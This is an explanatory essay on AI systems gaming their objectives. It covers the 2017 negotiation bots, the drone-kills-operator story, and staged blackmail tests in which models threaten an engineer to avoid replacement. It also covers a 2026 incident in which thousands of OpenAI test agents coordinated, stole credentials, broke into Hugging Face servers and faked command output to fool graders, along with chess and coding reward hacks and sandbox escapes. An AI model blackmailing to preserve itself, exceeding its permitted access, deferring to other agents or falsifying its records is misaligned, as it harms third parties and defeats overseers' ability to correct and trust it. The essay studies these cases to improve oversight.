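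Suppose two programs are dividing two books, a hat and three balls. The first gets 1 point for each book, 2 for the hat and 2 for each ball. The second gets 4 for each book, 2 for the hat and nothing for the balls. If the first takes the hat and the balls and the second takes the books, each earns 8 points, whether they agreed in good English or by repeating "ball" three times.

When the researchers let both programs keep learning, their wording drifted. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one program typed "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". This was a mild case of programs literally following an objective that did not require readable English.

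The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they stopped updating one program once it had learned to imitate people and trained the other by having it bargain with this program, which wrote ordinary English. They also had the learning program practise imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The best version simulated how a conversation might continue before sending each message. It averaged 8.3 points against a program that only imitated people, which averaged 4.2. Facebook described the drift and the remedy in a public post in June 2017, about six weeks before the panic.

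BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On 14 July the magazine Fast Co. Design published an article based on interviews with the researchers, which included a garbled exchange between two bots called Bob and Alice. The next day Elon Musk told a conference that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and he and Mark Zuckerberg soon quarrelled about it in public. On 29 July the website Inquisitr reused the exchange and compared the bots to Skynet, the computer that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times cited Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets that ran the story took it from IANS.

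The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that the British newspaper The Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?" and that Australia's Seven News had called the matter an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Press reports of a shutdown had some basis. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that his team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted, but that there had been no panic and the project was still running. He pointed out that if changing an experiment's settings counted as shutting down AI, researchers would be doing it every time they stopped a job on a computer.

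Corrections appeared within days but were easy to miss. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) kept its headline and added a note at the end explaining that fear had played no part in the shutdown. At The Hindu, one section printed the agency story on 1 August. Without needing any knowledge of AI, the editors of the main section looked for the primary source, found that the agency was only repeating a website's report, and dropped the story.

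The research paper contained a finding that deserved more attention than the shorthand. Some programs pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise", although nobody had programmed them to do this. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". Few of the people who negotiated with the programs seemed to realise they were dealing with machines, and the alarmed headlines above mention neither this nor the deception.

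People raised the same alarm in early 2026 about Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. Some agents appeared to ask for encrypted channels where humans couldn't read their messages. Kahn reports that a researcher checked three of the most widely shared screenshots. Two were traced to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Kahn explains any genuine requests by the models' training on a great deal of science fiction and on human posts asking to talk privately. Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, thinks the models had probably also been trained on the coverage of his experiment.

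Moltbook also had dangers that were easier to verify. A security company found an open database with 1.5 million access keys. In one analysis, 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions for hijacking other people's agents.

### The drone that killed nobody

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, he described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. In this account, the drone killed the operator for refusing permission. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

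This sounds like the racing boat that circled for points, but it depends on a detail that the summary left vague. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth a point each, and the operator forbids four of the strikes:

| What the drone does | Points if it may fire only after a yes | Points if it may fire unless it hears a no |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator first | 0 | 10 |
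| Destroys the communications tower first | 0 | 10 |

Killing the operator would help the drone only under the second rule, which lets it strike unless the operator says no. If it needed approval, killing the operator would leave it unable to strike. The simulation would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and the drone would have to hit them often enough in training to learn that doing so increased its reward. This is all possible, but a designer could remove the incentive by having the drone treat silence as a no.

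Specialists doubted the story from the start. Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that systems trained by reinforcement learning do surprising things, but rarely because they understand who controls them. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so it could never lose.

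The society published its summary on 26 May, but few people noticed until screenshots began to spread on 31 May, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*. Vice ran the story the next day, stating in its headline that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. At 8.37 that evening Vice put the headline's "kills" in quotation marks. By 12.55 a.m. it had added the Air Force's denial, and at 7.30 a.m. it reported that Hamilton had misspoken. He now called the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

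Anyone who returned to the article the next morning would have found the truth, but many people had no reason to return. The first version had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, Channel 4 reported. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) found an Instagram post with a screenshot of Vice's old headline, which no later edit to the article could change. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found more such posts, including one that read, "Where were you when they took over?" An article in the military magazine Task & Purpose still has the headline *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

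Sandboxx concluded that people had mostly ignored the correction. These examples fit that conclusion, though Sandboxx gives no figures for how many people saw the correction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military, because they thought the reported event "could have happened".

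The Air Force had an interest in denying the story, and outsiders can't inspect every simulation it runs. Still, the only witness withdrew his account. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that nobody has identified where the thought experiment came from.

Hamilton also said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. That goes too far, because a thought experiment can show that a scoring rule has a loophole, but only a real training run can show whether a system finds it. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* argues that the story also advertises the technology, since a drone that works out how to destroy its own control tower must be very clever. The technology critic Lee Vinsel calls this kind of warning "criti-hype".

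### Blackmail at an invented company

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page report on the model's safety, called a system card. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

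The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it did so 84% of the time even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reported that Claude Opus 4 also made such threats more often than earlier models.

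In June 2025 Anthropic followed this with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models did this much less often. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it in at least some runs.

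Anthropic cautioned that it had deliberately limited the models' options, so that they had to choose between failing at their goal and doing harm. It called the server room scenario extremely contrived. It also suspected that including the affair had led the models to expect it to be used, as an audience expects a gun on the wall in a play to be fired. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic said it knew of no case of such behaviour outside a test.

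Tests of whether models resist shutdown have also produced some alarming results, but it is similarly unclear how much the set-up contributed to them.

### Did the test corner the model?

Critics say that researchers who leave a model only one way to reach its goal have largely determined the result themselves. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* takes its headline from one of these critics and reports that experts disagree about what the findings show.

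The criticism is right about the percentages. Anthropic measured the 84% rate in one arranged situation, but nobody has measured how often that situation arises, which matters just as much. Suppose a company gives its agents 50 million tasks a year, and one task in a million involves both a threatened replacement and a compromising secret. The company should then expect 50 such situations a year and, at 84%, 42 attempts at blackmail. If the situation arises once in a billion tasks, the company should expect about one attempt every 24 years.

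The criticism is weaker as a reason to ignore the result. The model could have accepted its replacement, and in 16% of runs it didn't attempt blackmail. Car makers stage crash tests too, and those tests are useful because they show what a collision would do to passengers before one happens on the road. Quartz quotes a claim of this kind from the system card, that all the versions tested "can be made to act inappropriately" in pursuit of self-preservation.

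The system card also reports that Claude Opus 4 usually preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available. This is reassuring about ordinary offices, where an assistant can nearly always write to somebody, but less so about long unattended tasks, in which an agent may use up the permitted methods one by one.

A second objection is that the models may have suspected a test and acted out the story they thought the researchers wanted, much as Kahn thinks the Moltbook agents imitated science fiction. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

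If the model had only been play-acting for the testers, the second figure should have been higher. The gap suggests that when the model recognises a test, it will look safer than it is. But a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached its decision, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The result therefore counts against the play-acting theory but doesn't refute it.

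Even if imitation of villains in novels fully explains the blackmail, the danger remains, because an agent that imitates them can send a real threat. Kahn makes this point about the Moltbook agents, which could act on their users' computers.

The break-in at Hugging Face provides some outside support for the tests, since OpenAI's agents also used forbidden methods. But nobody had threatened to replace those agents, so the break-in doesn't show that a model would blackmail an engineer to stay in use.

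### Telling a useful test from a misleading one

A staged test is useful when it compares situations that differ in one respect. *Agentic Misalignment* made some comparisons of this kind. When Anthropic ran a version in which the model had no conflict with the company and its replacement would pursue the same goal, blackmail almost disappeared. This shows that the models weren't simply using any secret they came across. (The earlier result of 84% with a like-minded replacement doesn't fit well with this, so the details of the wording probably matter a lot.) Adding plain instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. This is probably the study's most practical finding, because many companies rely on such instructions.

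Facebook's experiment included a comparison, while the Air Force story had none because no test took place. Facebook's programs drifted away from English when both kept learning, but stayed close to it when the researchers stopped one from learning. The cause was therefore fairly clear before journalists called the result creepy.

What readers learn from a staged test also depends on whether reports describe its conditions along with the result. Fortune (2025) called the blackmail scenario fictional in its opening sentence, and PC Gamer warned that the 84% figure "requires context". Knutsson, in *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, described the fake companies correctly but also told readers that it was "happening right under our noses". The experiment was real, but that sentence presents its fictional scenario as fact. Green, in *When AI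 Blackmail Goes Viral*, says that the finding caused worldwide alarm nine months after Anthropic published it.

Researchers could make the next test harder to dismiss by giving the model several honest options, such as appealing to a manager, asking for a delay or reporting that it can't finish the task. They could then remove these options one at a time and publish the rate of blackmail at each step. If the model used blackmail only after every honest option was gone, companies would know to keep at least one available. If it used blackmail while honest options remained, critics could no longer say that the test had left it no alternative.

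## Can people notice and stop the harm in time?

Researchers who stage a test know when it starts and can read everything the model writes. In ordinary work, there may be nobody watching when a system does something unwanted. Recent incidents are documented in enough detail to check Wiener's warning that correction may come too late.

In one small case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

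Lemkin soon found out about the deletion because he was talking to the agent and the data was his. But the deletion was over before he knew about it, so he could not have stopped it. He recovered the data because Replit had kept an earlier copy. OpenAI had far more time to react a year later, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The tasks that nobody could finish

The agents were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task names a piece of software and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of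 agents, each meant to work alone. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that attacked Hugging Face used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The instructions allowed an agent to use only the named flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. But some of the flaws can't be used to get the flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its program threw away everything the flaw could produce, so it could never get the flag that way. It left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

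Of the 898 tasks, the 198 unsolved ones that Salvaggio pointed to made up 93% of those discussed on this message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they were allowed more reasoning. It lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. In effect, OpenAI had given thousands of agents a choice between failing and cheating, much as Anthropic had done on purpose in its blackmail tests.

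### A break-in that earned no points

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag through the named flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check:

| What the agent does | Result the agents expected | Actual result |
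|---|---|---|
| Gets the flag through the named flaw | Pass | Pass |
| Submits a flag it worked out some other way | Fail | Pass |
| Submits no flag because the task is impossible | Fail | Fail |

The agents spent days looking for a way to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't making. They called an agent "poisoned" if the correct flag already appeared in its records, because they expected the grader to find it there and disqualify the agent. OpenAI says this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

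The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts data from AI tests, which they thought might show how the grader worked. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60 were mainly looking for information about the grader, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work. An AI system sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. If the finding is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, because most of the agents already had them.

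These agents acted on a mistaken idea of how OpenAI would score them. That makes them different from the 2016 boat-racing agent that OpenAI presents as a precedent, which did raise its score by circling. An engineer who checked the real grader for loopholes would have found an easy one, but would have had no reason to expect a break-in.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had taken part in the attack. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the board while the newer agent was active. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan.

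These conventions often worked, but not always. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody answered. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of source code. They went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

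The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and data its users rely on. The agents were looking for information about a test, and a human attacker with the same access might have done far more damage.

### Is this still literal obedience?

Unlike the cleaning robot, these agents had instructions that ruled out other methods. Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others, including the agent that called the attack outside the intended scope, noted the problem and carried on. This was specification gaming by agents that could tell the behaviour was unwanted.

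Samuel could still have traced the behaviour to people. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted limits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but its software offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and earned the reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. The agents disobeyed what OpenAI told them but did what its training rewarded, so whether they were obedient depends on which of these counts as the instruction.

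Rewards for solving their own tasks don't easily explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to collect information for the others, even though this would probably ruin their own chances. One with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run early for such an experiment, but agreed after others pressed it, partly because it thought its own chances were already close to zero. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training in which agents worked in teams. Nobody had given these agents a common goal, but they picked one up from each other's messages.

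Agents also took orders from each other too readily. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Some agents refused. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. A few took steps to block the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

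Even the agents that refused did not warn anyone at OpenAI. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another correctly noted that it had no user to notify, because OpenAI had set up the test to run without one. A simple way to report trouble might have warned OpenAI days earlier, although most of these agents never looked for one.

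### Sixty-eight days

The first message that OpenAI knows of dates from 12 May, during a training run. An agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI lists the main events with their times, so the delays are easy to work out:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First unsanctioned message, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| Staff see an agent using the message board, about 26 May | Intrusion begins, 10 July | About 45 days |
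| Security staff trace an alert to the test, 27 June | Intrusion begins, 10 July | 13 days |
| Intrusion begins, 10 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | 6 days |
| Intrusion begins, 10 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the test, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff investigated and found that agents running ExploitGym were using an internal service as a message board and to reach other systems. The staff identified most of the problem two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, but the employees on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

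A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed that service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the messages, and closed the routes it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for such incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance.

People had plenty of time during these eight weeks, and some of them saw what was happening, so Wiener's worry about machines too fast for people to follow doesn't apply here. An organisation can respond too late even to a slow machine if the people who notice a problem cannot tell how serious it is or don't report it to those who can. This part of the story supports people who blame companies more than it supports people who fear uncontrollable machines.

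The agents took over most of Hugging Face's affected servers during a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious warnings reach an employee within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that these warnings used to take longer.

OpenAI's own response on 19 July is the best evidence for Wiener's argument about time. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents stole credentials from an OpenAI server, which they used to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. An hour and a quarter later they controlled an underlying machine, and then they created an administrator account. All of this happened after OpenAI's tool had raised the alarm and before anyone began to stop the test. (At 17:34, three minutes before that, one agent solved a task in the way the test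 intended.)

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company uses AI to separate real warnings from the many harmless ones in its security records, and says a combination of these warnings exposed the intruder. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody preparing one, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

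People therefore don't have to match a machine's speed unaided, though Wiener tended to assume they did. Identifying the agents' owner took longer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. After reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI got in touch again because its investigators had found stolen Hugging Face passwords and wanted the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

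OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not switched them on for these tests. They might have caught the agents much earlier. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this attack, so the monitor should do well on this attack. Its performance on an unfamiliar kind of attack would be better evidence.

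Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and many agents looked for ways to falsify theirs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a command's output. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning shows that they wanted to fool the automatic grader, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the records that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the two reports describe different records.

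### OpenAI's warning shot

On 26 August OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". It saw the incident as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, work together through forbidden channels and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The events of July support each of these claims, but they don't show that agents would resist being switched off.

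OpenAI's July test lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. After the incident, OpenAI ran the test with both and found that attempts to break into computer systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. It called these experiments preliminary.

A hundredfold reduction, from 700 attackers to seven, might not have been enough, because it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face passwords. But seven agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have found each other, and most of what the group achieved came from sharing discoveries. The effect on the whole group could therefore be larger or smaller than a hundredfold, and testing agents one at a time would not show which.

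OpenAI shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When it published its findings in late August, some work was resuming under new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun training models to say when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The company now expects staff to pause the work if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule would probably have given the agents far less time on 19 July.

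The pause was a real sacrifice and went further than most companies go after a software failure. But the company chose to pause and will decide when to resume. People who want governments to slow development would not be satisfied with that, while those who trust engineers could cite it as an example of correction working.

### What the outside inquiry could check

The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The report by Wijk and his colleagues provided some of those details. They read messages and reasoning that OpenAI had not published,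 and they corrected the company's early account of the agents' motive.

But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They and the company agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, so they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, the earlier message boards or the attack on its own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

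Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that the model often made mistakes and accepted the agents' view of events too readily, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that, when drafting, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they say they stand by their conclusions.

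The evidence about what the agents did in the second week of July is fairly good, because much of it consists of the agents' own messages. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew what, and why nobody stopped the test in June, matters more for judging whether people can notice harm in time, but it comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The other companies

Other developers' disclosures make it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body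 that tests models, reported a further case involving Claude.

Anthropic's cases were closer to literal obedience than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, so they attacked real systems when instructed to attack imaginary ones. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned in its September assessment, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

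These incidents do not seem to have required a large group of cooperating agents or an elaborate plot. Like OpenAI's incident, they involved a test of hacking skill and a barrier that failed. The rare combination that OpenAI described may explain why its incident grew so large, but not why models keep getting out of such tests.

### Stopping was easier than noticing

Once people decided to stop the agents, they mostly succeeded. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents could no longer log in with their passwords, and at least two waited. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. Neither company reported that an agent had copied itself elsewhere to avoid shutdown.

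Luck helped Hugging Face, though, because most of the agents on the board, including the main organisers of the attack, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before it shut out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended those agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found stolen keys and code that earlier agents had stored in an internal service, and used them to regain administrator access. Staff could delete the administrator accounts and replace the keys, but the agents had already copied and read private data, which staff could not undo. A company that plans to switch off a system in an emergency also has to search for anything the system left behind.

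Wiener was right that correction can come too late, but the machine's speed was only part of the reason in July 2026. People noticed early signs and misjudged them, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Both faults have known remedies. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and the incident would now be evidence that ordinary supervision works.

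Unannounced drills would test this better than another accident. Outside investigators could secretly add agents to a company's real training runs and have them harmlessly imitate forbidden behaviour, sometimes openly and sometimes in disguise, including at weekends. The investigators would record how long the staff took to notice, decide and stop the agents, and would publish the cases that nobody caught. They would then compare the total time with how long a real agent would need to do something irreversible. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first command to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. At that speed, a company would have a comfortable margin if it reliably stopped such agents within one hour, but none if it took nine days to notice them.

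## Does the problem shrink as systems become more capable?

The boat that circled its lagoon in 2016 had no information about what a race is for. Ten years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had read the rules of their test, and some wrote that they were breaking them. AI systems had become far more capable over that decade, and people had made opposite predictions about how that would affect the problem.

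Some people predict that harmful literalness will disappear as systems learn more about people. On this view, it comes from ignorance, and a system that understands people will do what they mean. The household robot that cooks the cat lacks the understanding of any current chatbot, which can explain why the owner would be horrified.

The rival prediction is that a more capable system finds more ways to follow the wording of a task without achieving its purpose. A simple cleaning robot can only tip out its bin. One that can recognise its own camera can also cover the lens, and one that can write software might change the record of its points.

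### Knowing what people want and doing it

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had seven models play chess against a strong chess program. TIME reported that older models such as GPT-4o tried to cheat only when researchers prompted them to, but OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tried unprompted. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) gives the rates as 37% for o1-preview and 11% for R1, over hundreds of trials with each model. In one game it was losing, o1-preview altered the file that recorded the position, and its opponent resigned.

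This fits the second prediction, since the newer models were the ones that cheated. It is weaker evidence that o1-preview could identify the trick as unwanted, because the model's output described its task as being to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", which is a defensible reading of the instruction.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested that point. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program, but o3 planned to return an answer that the scoring software had already worked out and to interfere with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

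Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. Even when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

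The first prediction was right that systems would come to understand people better, but they don't necessarily act on that understanding. METR's explanation is that its tests probably resembled the part of o3's training that rewarded high scores more than the part that rewarded following instructions.

Models that learn to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks sometimes also deceived people, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged work. This happened only under some conditions, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat cheating on tests as harmless.

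By July 2026 the models' understanding was still uneven. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their own cheating after hacking tests, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Some of those answers may reflect misunderstanding. In other cases the model had clearly recognised the problem. The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then carrying them out.

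### Which models cheat most

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. The tasks in the second set were harder, and the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made loopholes easier to find.

Comparing models on the same test is therefore safer. AISI did this with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 9.1% and 7.8%. AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concluded that how a company trains a model strongly affects how often the model cheats.

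The range is much wider in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a company that tests AI systems launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results:

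| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company, as the results for Anthropic and Google show.

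Anthropic has measured behavior closer to the July break-in by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that the new model is also better at finding software flaws. A new model can therefore be better at hacking than its predecessor and still leave its sandbox less often.

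These results count against the strong form of both predictions. If capability alone made systems cheat more, Mythos 5.2 should have cheated more than Mythos 5. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat in more than half of runs despite being far more capable than the chatbots of a few years ago, so capability alone doesn't make systems behave either. Cheating most likely fell where it did because some developers worked on the problem, as people who trust engineers to correct such faults would expect.

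### What happens when one agent sees another cheat

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included an incorrect test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to give up and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

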